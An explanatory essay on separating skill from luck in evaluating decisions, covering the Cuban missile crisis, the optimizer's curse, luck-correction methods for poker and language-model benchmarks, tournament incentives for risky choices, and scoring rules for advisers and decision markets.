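In October 1962, American reconnaissance photographs revealed that the Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade instead of an air strike. After thirteen days, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. The crisis ended without nuclear war, but historians disagree about how much of that was due to Kennedy's judgment.

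Early accounts of the Cuban missile crisis by Kennedy's supporters described brilliant crisis management. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, says that later research instead describes a "dangerous draw", which the two sides reached after misconceptions, miscalculation, a last-minute compromise and good luck. According to the American Scholar's review of Serhii Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly*, opinions range from the view that both leaders had matters under control and were determined to avoid a conflict, to the historian Martin Sherwin's view that the world escaped by "plain dumb luck", which Plokhy shares. The phrase comes from Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who advised Kennedy.

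Much of the case for luck concerns events that neither leader directed. *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think* (The Spectator Australia, 2021) recounts how American ships used practice depth charges late on 27 October to force a nuclear-armed Soviet submarine to the surface. Big Issue points out that Kennedy and Khrushchev had limited control over their forces, and that local commanders sometimes had to decide whether to start shooting.

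From Kennedy's point of view, the reaction of the officers on that submarine was luck. But a president can foresee that some commander might act alone, so any rating of the decision to send the ships should include that risk, whether or not anyone fired.

The peaceful ending can't settle the argument because both sides would have expected it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a judge thinks Kennedy's handling of the crisis was equally likely to have been prudent, with a 2% chance of nuclear war, or reckless, with a 33% chance. Once the crisis ends peacefully:

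P(prudent, after peace) = 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.67) ≈ 59%

The peaceful outcome raises the judge's confidence that the handling was prudent from 50% to 59%. The judge would need to see eight such crises end peacefully to be 95% sure. To distinguish a 2% risk from a 5% risk with the same confidence, the judge would need to see 95 peaceful endings. A nuclear war would have been much stronger evidence, lowering the judge's confidence from 50% to about 6%.

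Historians therefore argue from documents, which show what the leaders knew and intended, and from near misses such as the submarine. This is process grading. A near miss shows that war was possible, but historians still have to estimate how close it came. Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* examines how dangerous the crisis really was and criticizes commentators for cherry-picking the "just lucky" reading to support policies they already prefer.

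### Picking the best of many

Organisations often choose one adviser from a large field. The best record tends to overstate that adviser's skill, even if every record is accurate on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe this problem for any decision maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. None of the estimates is biased, but choosing the highest tends to select the option with the luckiest error, so the decision maker should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. Their 2007 correction changed some of the simulated figures but not the finding that the disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further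 apart.

Good judgment is especially hard to tell from luck when advisers have short records. If 20 advisers handle ten cases each, with a 50% chance of success in each case, the best record will average 7.9 successes, and there is a 68% chance that at least one adviser will have eight or more. The adviser with the best record will still average only five successes in the next ten cases.

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to start from what is known about the whole group and let each record move the estimate only as far as its reliability justifies. A paper published the following year also used this approach, according to *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a blog post by one of that paper's authors. Suppose advisers' true success rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The weight that a ten-case record deserves is the variance in skill divided by the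 total variance:

Weight = 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.25/10) ≈ 1/11

An adviser with eight successes out of ten is 30 points above the average, and one-eleventh of 30 is about 3. The best estimate of this adviser's true success rate is therefore about 53%. It would still make sense to hire this adviser over the others, but not to pay much extra.

This adjustment corrects the estimate of the winner's skill. It doesn't change who wins when everyone has the same number of cases, and the winner may not be among the best. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated a forecasting tournament with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors were spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate never won.

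In the same model, the more accurate of two forecasters usually wins. One with a typical error of 10 points beats one with a typical error of 15 points about three times in four. To see how the paradox arises, suppose that a tournament has 100 events, each with a true probability of 50%. A contestant's score is the sum of the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes, and the lowest score wins. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and scores 25. A contestant who says 40% or 60% at random averages 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and has roughly a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. With ten such contestants, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 80%. In a large tournament, the best forecasters give nearly the same answers and get nearly the same score, while hundreds of less accurate contestants err in different directions and some of them score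 better by luck.

The extreme version depends on the model's assumptions. When Aldous assumed that even the best contestants had typical errors of 15 points, the most accurate were again the most likely to win, though less reliably than one might expect. The simulation also assumes that contestants' errors are independent, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction.

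There is also evidence that real tournaments identify skill. Aldous quotes research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who moved the top performers into elite teams each year. These "superforecasters" stayed highly accurate over hundreds of new questions. If their first results had been mostly luck, their accuracy should have fallen back towards the average. Retesting winners on new cases is a simple protection against the optimizer's curse, but strategic advisers may not have new cases to be tested on. A contest with one prize can also favour entrants who gamble.

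### Dealing both sides the same cards

Bridge players can remove much of the luck without playing more hands. In a duplicate match, two teams play each deal at two tables. One team holds the North and South cards at the first table and the East and West cards at the second. A strong hand gives neither team an overall advantage, because each team holds it at one of the tables.

The saving comes from a term that the adviser calculation left out. When two results tend to rise and fall together, the variance of their difference is smaller:

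Variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance measures how much the two advisers' results vary together, and it is zero if the results are independent. If they worked on the same cases and their results had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference would fall by half, and about 67 cases would be enough instead of 133.

In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) used duplicate play to test ten language models at two-player poker. They shuffled the decks in advance for sequences of 100 hands, and each pair of models played every sequence twice, swapping seats and cards. Each pair played 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000.

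GPT-5.2 was clearly ahead, winning 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands. (A big blind is a compulsory bet that serves as the unit of stakes.) But luck still left some of the rankings uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 won 17.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 12.8, and their ranges of uncertainty overlapped slightly after about 180,000 hands each. Three of the losing models were also hard to rank against each other. Duplicate play can't remove all the luck, because the two games diverge once the models act differently, and a card that helps one player may then arrive in a different situation.

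Negotiation tests can borrow the idea by giving every model the same scenarios. This is impossible in real diplomacy, because a crisis can't be rerun with the governments' positions exchanged and no memory of the first run. Forecasting comes closer to this, since a hundred people can answer the same question without affecting the outcome. A government choosing between policy recommendations follows one and never sees how the others would have turned out.

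### Subtracting the luck of the cards

Another method leaves the game alone and corrects the score afterwards. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, developed it for poker, and the name is short for "action-informed value assessment tool". It needs an estimate of how much each position in the game is worth to a player. For every card the dealer turns over, the method compares what the position was worth on average before the card with what it is worth after it:

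Adjusted result = actual result + (average value before the card − value after the card)

Suppose a player has bet everything with one card to come. She has an 80% chance of winning 100 chips and a 20% chance of losing 100, so her position is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 chips. If the bad card comes, she loses 100 and the correction is 60 − (−100) = 160, which makes her adjusted result 60. If the good card comes, she wins 100 and the correction is 60 − 100 = −40, so her adjusted result is again 60.

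Poor value estimates make the method less effective, but the adjusted result is still right on average as long as the chances of the cards are correct. Suppose the evaluator values the position at 80 after the good card and −60 after the bad one. The average before the card is then 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 60 = 52, so the adjusted results are 100 + 52 − 80 = 72 and −100 + 52 + 60 = 12. They still average 0.8 × 72 + 0.2 × 12 = 60, but they differ by 60 chips, compared with 200 for the raw results.

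The dealer's cards are only part of the luck in poker. Good players vary their bets at random so that opponents can't read them, and a random choice can turn out luckily too. If the evaluator knows one player's strategy, meaning the probability of each action in each situation, AIVAT corrects for that player's random choices in the same way. It also averages over the other hidden cards that the player could have held. Burch and colleagues measured what each step saved over a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em:

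| What the score corrects for | Standard deviation per hand, in chips | Hands needed, compared with raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.96 | 100% |
| Cards dealt | 21.29 | 67% |
| Cards dealt, with averages over the known player's possible hands | 16.07 | 38% |
| All of these and the known player's random choices (AIVAT) | 8.10 | 10% |

The number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so cutting the standard deviation to less than a third reduces the hands needed by about 90%. That can decide whether an expensive match has a clear winner. In 2015 four professionals played 80,000 hands against a program called Claudico and beat it by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands. Poker professionals consider that a huge margin, but it was on the edge of statistical significance. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim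 and Sandholm, 2026) reports that in another match the program Pluribus lost chips overall to human professionals, yet AIVAT showed that it was the stronger player.

Researchers now use the method on language models. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each model play 5,000 hands against their own company's poker program. After the correction for luck, GPT-5.3 lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands and GPT-5.4 lost 17.8. With standard deviations of 3 and 3.7, the two are too close to rank. GPT-4 lost 136, so it is clearly worse. The hands for GPT-5.4 alone cost $1,915, and getting the same precision from raw scores would have cost around $19,000.

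The saving can be larger still. In *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026), the correction cut the variance by a median factor of 54 across 15 set-ups of language-model poker agents. The number of hands saved depended on how strict a guarantee the evaluator wanted. Under a stopping rule that is accurate for large samples, estimating a win rate to within one big blind took a median of 74 times as many hands with raw scores as with corrected ones. Under a rule designed to be valid at any sample size, it took only 1.37 times as many, because that rule must allow for the largest possible win or loss however small the observed variation is.

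Evaluators can also undo the benefit by stopping when the results look favourable. Li and colleagues simulated a leaderboard with no real effect. Repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence interval and stopping at the first favourable result produced a false finding 61% of the time.

Choosing the value estimates after seeing the results is even worse. Kim and Sandholm did this deliberately with 10,000 hands from the Pluribus match. With one set of values, every player appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible in a game where one player's gain is another's loss. With other sets, the same player could appear to be either a statistically significant winner or a statistically significant loser. They conclude that evaluators must fix the values before they look at the data.

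To apply AIVAT to a policy decision, we would need to know the probabilities of the chance events and the strategy of at least one side, and everyone would need to have agreed beforehand on a measure of how good each situation is. In poker, the rules determine the probabilities of the cards, and a computer player's strategy can be written down. In a policy decision, the probabilities may be unknown, as was the probability that a Soviet submarine commander would fire.

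If a model treats everything after the choice as luck, correcting for luck removes the result completely, and the grade depends only on the model's assumed probabilities. In the case of the Seattle pass, Anderson's model gave Seattle an 84.3% chance of winning before the throw and no chance after the interception. The adjusted result is 0 + (0.843 − 0) = 0.843, which is the model's original estimate.

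Financial markets fall in between, because the options a trader rejected have public prices. For every purchase and sale in the 91 runs, Wang calculated what the same trade would have earned with a random share from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. An agent with no skill would land, on average, at the 50th percentile of these random trades. The language models' runs landed at the 54th, with almost as many unusually bad runs as unusually good ones, and Wang concludes that their picks were no better than random. The comparison works because an account of $100,000 is too small to have changed the prices of the other shares. There is no comparable way to calculate what would have happened if Kennedy had ordered the air strike he decided against.

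## When does rewarding results encourage risk-taking?

Rewarding results encourages bad gambles when only the best results win a prize, when pay depends on reaching a threshold, when advisers don't bear their full losses, or when disasters are too rare to appear in the record. It does not encourage risk-taking by itself, because if the reward rises in proportion to the result and each adviser handles enough cases, advisers earn the most by choosing the plans with the highest expected value, whether those are safe or risky. Learning from results can also make people too cautious, since someone who drops a risky option after early bad luck never finds out that it was good.

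Paying advisers in proportion to results gives them no financial reason to take a gamble that is worse on average, but it can leave some of them too cautious. Suppose a safe plan always yields 1 point, while a risky plan has a 30% chance of yielding 3 points and otherwise yields nothing. The risky plan averages 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points. If a client pays $10,000 per point, the adviser earns an average of $10,000 per case from the safe plan and $9,000 from the risky one, so an adviser who wants the highest average income will choose the safe plan. If the risky plan succeeded 40% of the time, it would average 1.2 points, and the same adviser would switch to it, as a client who cares about averages would want. An adviser who dislikes an uncertain income might still choose the safe plan.

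### Prizes for the best results

Now suppose that 100 advisers handle one case each, 50 with the safe plan and 50 with the risky one, and a client lists the ten with the highest scores. About 15 of those using the risky plan will score 3 and finish above everyone using the safe plan. There is about a 96% chance that at least ten will do so, and the list will then contain only advisers who used the risky plan. In their next cases they will average 0.9, less than advisers who use the safe plan. This is worse than the optimizer's curse, where the adviser with the best record is usually still a sensible choice.

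Judging advisers on more cases corrects this slowly. After 100 cases each, about 11 of the 50 gamblers will still have a higher total than every safe adviser. After 1,000 cases each, fewer than one will on average.

The effect reverses if the firm dismisses its bottom ten instead of promoting its top ten. About 35 gamblers end their first case with nothing, so the firm would almost certainly dismiss only gamblers.

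The list in this example picks out people who were already using the risky plan, so nobody has to gamble deliberately. But a prize gives contestants a reason to switch to the risky plan. If one prize goes to the highest score and everyone else plays safe, a contestant who gambles wins 30% of the time. One who plays safe wins a third of the time with three contestants, but only a quarter of the time with four. With seven or more contestants, gambling gives the better chance of winning whatever the others do.

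Economists call a contest that pays people by rank a tournament. Lazear and Rosen, who founded tournament theory, started from the problem that firms often can't observe how hard their employees work, so paying for observed effort invites shirking. Rewarding output can then work better. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) let contestants choose how much risk to take as well as how hard to work. The only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that no contestant could gain by changing alone, combined excessive risk with low effort.

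Risk and effort are linked because luck makes effort less decisive. Take two equally hard-working people whose results follow bell curves with a standard deviation of σ. If one of them works a little harder and raises her average result by a small amount δ, then:

Increase in her chance of winning ≈ 0.28 × δ / σ

Doubling the spread of results halves what a contestant gains from extra work. Hvide found that giving the top prize to the "most moderate" output rather than the highest could sustain low risk and high effort, and suggested that this might help explain workplace norms that seem to promote mediocrity.

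A firm may care more about finding its ablest people than about effort. In *Risk Taking in Selection Contests*, Hvide and Kristiansen (2000) studied this problem with able and less able contestants, who each choose between a safe and a risky approach. They proved that a stronger or larger field can reduce the chance that an able contestant wins.

The following example, with numbers chosen to fit their model, shows how. An able contestant who plays safe scores 3, and a less able one scores 2. Anyone who gambles scores 4 if the gamble succeeds and 1 if it fails. It succeeds 30% of the time for able contestants and 25% for less able ones. Gambling therefore lowers everyone's average score. Contestants know what share of the pool is able, but not who their opponents are.

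If 45% of the pool is able and two people compete, a less able contestant who plays safe wins only against another less able one, and then only half the time, which gives a 27.5% chance. That beats the 25% from gambling, so everyone plays safe. An able contestant wins unless both are less able:

1 − 0.55² ≈ 70%

If the firm recruits better people and 55% of the pool is able, playing safe gives a less able contestant only a 22.5% chance, so the less able gamble. An able contestant now wins whenever both are able, and 75% of the time when only one is:

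0.55² + 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.75 ≈ 67%

Adding a third contestant to the original pool does more damage. Less able contestants would win only about 10% of the time if everyone played safe, so they gamble, and the chance that an able contestant wins falls from 70% to 57%.

This doesn't happen in every contest, since a better pool also helps directly by supplying more able contestants. The result depends on whether the extra competition makes people change their approach. In another version that Hvide and Kristiansen tried, contestants could increase the spread of their results without limit, and the less able gambled so heavily that the winner was effectively random.

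Investment funds compete in a similar way. Hvide and Kristiansen cite evidence that the managers with the highest returns in one year attract most of the new money in the following years. Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) cite several studies in which funds took excessive risks to get onto year-end lists of top performers.

### When a bold success is a bad sign

A rare success can be a sign of poor judgment. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argued that people who correctly predict an extreme event may be worse forecasters than those who miss it. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, they reasoned that extreme events are so rare that managers who use all the available information seldom predict them. People who rely on intuition or overreact to a promising sign predict extreme events more often, so they are right about them more often.

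A simplified model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that sales of new products follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a big hit is anything above 2. Forecasters see an early estimate of each product's sales, which includes a random error with the same standard deviation. The best forecast is half the estimate, because on average half of the estimate's distance from 0 is error. A careful forecaster halves the estimate, while a rash one takes it at face value.

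| | Careful forecaster | Rash forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Share of big hits predicted | 6% | 64% |
| Share of predicted big hits that happen | 61% | 18% |

If the two types are equally common, someone who correctly predicts a particular hit has about a 91% chance of being rash. Clients who count only successes will hire the worse forecaster, but they can tell the two types apart if they also count the predicted hits that flopped.

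Denrell and Fang tested the idea in two laboratory experiments and on the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters. The survey data covered about 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005, according to a Boston Globe account repeated in FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011). An outcome counted as extreme if it was 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists with better records on extreme outcomes had worse records overall.

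In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, a Harvard Business Review interview, Denrell (2013) said that the analyst who correctly predicted the most extreme outcomes got six right. But his forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, against 17.4% for the other experts. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, came closest in the last period by predicting high inflation when most others did not. He credited a visit to a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

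The data support the part of the argument about selection, that choosing people for spectacular successes tends to favor those who make bold predictions. They don't show that rewards made anyone bolder, and Denrell says he and Fang chose the survey because its forecasters had no incentive to make optimistic predictions. The sample is also small, with three years of forecasts by about 50 people, and the most striking figure comes from a single analyst.

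Denrell goes further and says we can learn nothing about competence from a successful bold prediction. That seems too strong as a general claim, and he limits it by contrasting trading with sprinting. An unskilled runner can't win the Olympic 100 metres by luck, so winning it is good evidence of ability. Strategic advice is probably closer to trading, since its results depend heavily on events the adviser doesn't control.

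### Pass marks and limited losses

An adviser with no rivals may still have reason to gamble if pay doesn't rise and fall evenly with results. The table shows the average pay for the safe plan, which always yields 1, and the risky plan, which yields 3 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing.

| Pay rule | Safe plan | Risky plan |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 per point | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| $10,000 for a result of 2 or more | $0 | $3,000 |
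| $10,000 for a result of 1 or more | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| $10,000 per point, up to 2 points | $10,000 | $6,000 |

With a pass mark of 2, the worse plan pays better because the safe plan can never reach the mark. A pass mark of 1 strongly favours the safe plan. Ambitious targets meant to get more out of advisers may therefore lead them to gamble more instead, especially late in the year if they have fallen behind. A ceiling on pay discourages gambling because it removes part of the reward for the gamble's best result.

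Sometimes a decision-maker really does need to reach a threshold, and taking a risk to reach it is sensible. Seattle was four points behind in the last seconds of the Super Bowl, so an easy kick for three points would still have left it behind. But if an adviser's pay depends on reaching a threshold that doesn't matter to the client, the adviser may take risks that aren't in the client's interests.

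A limit on penalties works like a pass mark that the safe plan can't reach. Suppose that another gamble gains 3 or loses 3 with equal probability, so that it averages zero. If the adviser earns $10,000 for each point gained and pays nothing for losses, the gamble earns an average of $15,000, against $10,000 for the safe plan. If the adviser can lose up to $10,000, then:

Average pay for the gamble = 0.5 × $30,000 − 0.5 × $10,000 = $10,000

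The two plans now pay the same. The safe plan pays better only if the client can take more than $10,000 from the adviser. Many advisers face no such penalty, because the worst a client can do is dismiss them. Developers can create the same problem in training by clipping rewards, which means raising any reward below a set minimum to that minimum.

### Rare disasters

Imagine a policy that gains 1 in 99% of cases and loses 200 in the other 1%. Its expected value is negative:

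0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01

The chance of seeing no loss in 50 cases is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, so most advisers who recommend this policy 50 times will have a perfect record and a total gain of 50. On average, though, the policy loses about 50 over that many cases. It takes about 300 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss.

Proportional pay gives the right incentive here in principle, because the policy loses money on average and the adviser would share the loss. But an adviser who handles a few dozen cases in a career will probably collect the gains and leave before the loss arrives. The limit on penalties makes this worse. If an adviser can lose at most ten ordinary gains after a disaster, the policy is worth an average of 0.99 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89 ordinary gains per case to the adviser. The adviser would profit on average unless the penalty was at least 99 ordinary gains.

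The perfect record, like the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis, is only weak evidence. Suppose an unbiased judge starts out thinking that this policy and a truly safe one are equally likely. After 50 good results, the judge should be only 62% confident that the policy is the safe one.

According to *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, people who learn about risks from experience instead of from a description of the odds generally choose as if rare events were less likely than they are. Someone who has never seen a particular disaster may not know that it is possible.

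### The hot stove effect

Early bad results can lead to the opposite error. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. People who drop an option after a bad result get no more information about it, so they can't discover that they were unlucky. People who start with good luck keep choosing the option, and further results correct their overestimate of it. Denrell and March argued that this makes learners avoid risky and unfamiliar options even if they don't dislike risk.

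Suppose the safe plan still yields 1, but the risky plan now yields 3 half the time and nothing otherwise. The risky plan is better because it averages 1.5. A learner tries it and continues as long as the plan's average yield so far is at least 1. Half of all learners get nothing on the first try and give up.

Some of the others give up later. A success puts the learner 2 points ahead of the safe plan and a failure costs 1 point, so a learner who is 2 ahead has to lose three points on balance before giving up. If q is the probability of eventually giving up, then:

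q = 0.5 + 0.5 × q³

The solution is about 0.62, so 62% of learners end up permanently with the worse plan. Under the same rule, every learner eventually abandons the original gamble, which is correct because it averages only 0.9, so the only lasting errors are overly cautious ones.

Learners can underestimate an option without giving up on it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which an option has an average payoff of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Learners try it twice, then ten more times if their average so far is positive and only once more if it is not. The mean of their final averages is −0.141 instead of zero, and 58.7% of those averages are negative.

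This happens because later results dilute early ones. On average, an early average of +1 shrinks to about +0.17 after ten more tries, while an early average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67 after one more. If the standard deviation is 5 instead of 1, the error is five times as large, so learners underrate the most variable options most.

Denrell also proved that careful reasoning only partly solves the problem. Learners who apply Bayes' rule, and so allow for how little evidence they have, make estimates that are right on average across all the options they might face. But in the case he analysed, where payoffs and initial beliefs both follow bell curves, more than half of them still end up underrating the option, with a few large overestimates offsetting the many small underestimates.

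A client who dismisses an adviser after one failure may never learn that the adviser was good, which is an example of the hot stove effect. Negotiators can make the same mistake about trust. Denrell cites research that uses the effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are, since someone who stops cooperating after one betrayal gets few chances to learn whether others can be trusted. He also cites a finance study that used it to explain how much risk executives take.

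*Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* varied two settings in a standard computer model of trial-and-error learning. Harmful caution became prominent only when the learner gave recent results a lot of weight or nearly always chose the option that currently looked best. Slower learning and more experimentation reduced it.

Early bad results can make people avoid risk, but this effect can fade. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* found that participants' avoidance weakened as they gained new experience. That can happen only if people keep trying the risky option, or at least see how it performs.

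Seeing the results of the option not taken should remove the hot stove effect, because people still learn about options they avoid. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* used this to test how much the effect contributes to people's slowness to adapt. When participants saw only the results of their own choices, they picked the better option 67% of the time if the risky option had got worse and 44% if it had improved. When they also saw what the other option paid, the figures were 64% and 52%. The gap fell by about half, so the hot stove effect probably explains part of it, but people were slow to notice improvements even when they saw both results.

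A learner may give up a good risk or keep taking a bad one, depending largely on how often the risk fails. Many people abandon a good gamble after one try if it fails half the time, but they usually see no reason to drop a bad policy that fails once in a hundred cases. Both errors can occur in the same organisation. Most of its advisers may give up worthwhile risks after an early failure, while it promotes the few whose gambles succeeded.

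### Language models

The usual objective in reinforcement learning is risk-neutral. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training as a search for the behaviour with the highest expected reward, so a model gains nothing from a gamble that lowers its average reward. The paper proposes a different method for developers who want their models to avoid risk.

This risk neutrality applies to the reward, which may not match what the developer values. If a model is rewarded only for reaching a pass mark, it should gamble whenever the safe option can't pass. Training could also produce a hot stove effect, in which a model that learns from its own attempts tries an option less often after that option fails early on.

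No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether rewarding results changes a language model's attitude to risk, though one may exist. The closest work, *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025), measured how Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct chose between gambles, then used those measurements to find patterns in the model's internal activity that shift its choices towards or away from risk. This suggests that training could also change a model's attitude to risk, but not that rewarding results does so.

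Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model on the same tasks, some with proportional rewards and others with a pass mark or a limit on losses. They would then offer every copy unfamiliar choices between a guaranteed amount and a gamble with the same average payoff. If copies trained under different reward rules chose differently, the rules would have changed the model's general attitude to risk, not only its tactics in the training tasks.

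## How can an adviser be paid for results without being paid for luck?

A client can pay an adviser a share of what the chosen option earns, after subtracting the effects of any luck that can be measured, such as a recession that affects every adviser's cases. The share gives the adviser a reason to recommend the best option, and the subtraction makes the pay less random, though luck that nobody can measure still affects the pay. Paying for accurate forecasts instead can backfire, because the client sees the result of only one option and the adviser influences which one it is.

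### Talking a client out of the better option

Suppose option A succeeds with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.1, and only the adviser knows this. The client asks for both probabilities and takes whichever option the adviser reports as more likely to succeed. The client then rewards accuracy by paying more for a lower Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0.

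If the adviser is honest, the client takes A:

Expected loss = 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

If the adviser reports A at 0.05 and is honest about B, the client takes B:

Expected loss = 0.1 × (1 − 0.1)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.1)² = 0.09

The lie improves the adviser's expected score and cuts the client's chance of success from 60% to 10%. It also goes undetected, because nobody sees how A would have turned out. If the client had taken A anyway, the adviser's expected loss from reporting 0.05 would have been 0.54.

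A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if an honest forecast has a better expected score than any other forecast. The Brier score is strictly proper for tomorrow's weather, which the forecaster can't change. It fails here because the adviser's forecast affects which event takes place. B's likely failure is easier to predict than A's uncertain success, so the adviser can expect a better score by steering the decision towards B.

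Now suppose the client pays $10,000 for a success and nothing for a failure. The adviser expects $6,000 from A and $1,000 from B, and so wants the client to take A.

This difficulty disappears when the relevant facts become known whatever the client does. An adviser who recommends buying a company's shares can be scored on the share price even if the client doesn't buy. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a score of this kind, which gives each recommendation the value it would have had in the state of the world later observed. This doesn't work for a peace offer that a government never makes, because nobody can observe what the offer would have led to.

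### Decision markets

In a prediction market, traders take turns revising a shared forecast, and each earns money according to how much their revision improved it. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to make decisions. A decision market has one forecast for each option. The client chooses the option with the best final forecast and cancels the bets on the others.

In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) credit Othman and Sandholm (2010) with showing that these markets don't reward honesty as ordinary prediction markets do. In their example, a company is choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If she says so, the company switches to wind, and she earns nothing for her correction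 because the bets on solar are cancelled. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, which is the worse investment, and she expects to gain 2/9 of a point for improving the solar forecast.

Othman and Sandholm also proved a more general limit, which *Beyond Self-Resolution* restates. If the client always takes the option with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee both an honest recommendation and an honest forecast for the recommended option. A symmetric rule, such as the Brier score, treats success and failure alike, so a 60% forecast of success that comes true gets the same score as a 60% forecast of failure that comes true. Othman and Sandholm did find rules that achieve both aims when there are only two outcomes, good and bad, but those rules have to favour the good outcome.

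Chen and colleagues keep the accuracy score and change how the client chooses. They proved that forecasting honestly for every option is always the best strategy in a decision market only if each option has some chance of being taken and the client divides the score by that chance. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know that some questions are more likely to be marked, they will neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and weighting the unlikely ones more heavily.

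Suppose the client takes the option with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. An honest adviser's expected loss is then:

0.95 × (0.24 / 0.95) + 0.05 × (0.09 / 0.05) = 0.33

The chances cancel out, so the adviser can't gain by changing which option the client favours. Reporting A at 0.05 would raise the expected loss to 0.63.

This remedy makes the adviser's pay much noisier. In one case in 200, the client tries B and it succeeds. The honest adviser, who gave B a 10% chance, then has a loss of 0.81 / 0.05 = 16.2, which is about 49 times the average. The client can make such shocks milder by trying the weaker option more often, but only by giving up more successes:

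| Chance of taking the weaker option | Fall in the client's success rate | Standard deviation of an honest adviser's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 percentage points | 0.40 |
| 5% | 2.5 percentage points | 1.13 |
| 1% | 0.5 percentage points | 2.56 |

If the client could see the results of both options in every case, the standard deviation would be only 0.26. With a 5% chance of taking the weaker option, the client therefore needs about 19 times as many cases to measure an adviser's accuracy equally well. The proof doesn't account for this because it assumes that advisers care only about their average score. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that moves the risk from whoever runs the market to a third party but doesn't remove it.

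The client must also be willing to take an option that looks bad. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't need to know the exact chance that the client will choose each option, but they do need to trust that every option has some chance. They may believe this of a company testing two web pages, but it is much harder to believe of a president choosing between a blockade and an air strike.

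Other designs avoid random choice. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring experts on observable stand-ins for each option's consequences, so that the scores don't depend on what the client chooses. A ministry might run a small pilot of every policy and score its advisers on the pilots. Their pay would still depend on luck in the pilots, and they would have little reason to consider anything a pilot couldn't reveal.

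Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, has advisers compete for a fixed total, so one adviser's gain is another's loss. The client takes the most favourable forecast for each option and chooses the option whose forecast is best. If two advisers both know the true odds for options A and B, and one falsely reports A at 0.05 while the other honestly reports 0.6, the client still chooses A, and the liar's expected score is 0.30 lower than the honest adviser's. Overstating B doesn't help either, because the client would then choose B and see how it turned out. The design also removes some luck, since two advisers who give the same forecast tie whatever happens. But when they tie, neither earns more than a fixed fee, even if both did excellent work.

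Uncertainty about what other advisers will say can replace a random choice. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), people report at the same time, without seeing one another's reports, so nobody can be sure which decision will result. Under certain conditions, this makes honesty the best strategy even though the reports fully determine the decision. A sole adviser does not have this uncertainty.

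### Selling the adviser a stake

A client who needs only a recommendation can offer one adviser a percentage of the profit. Chen and colleagues showed that a client who wants the highest expected value can then follow the recommendation every time. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer found that every payment rule that gives an adviser no reason to recommend a worse option amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the client's project.

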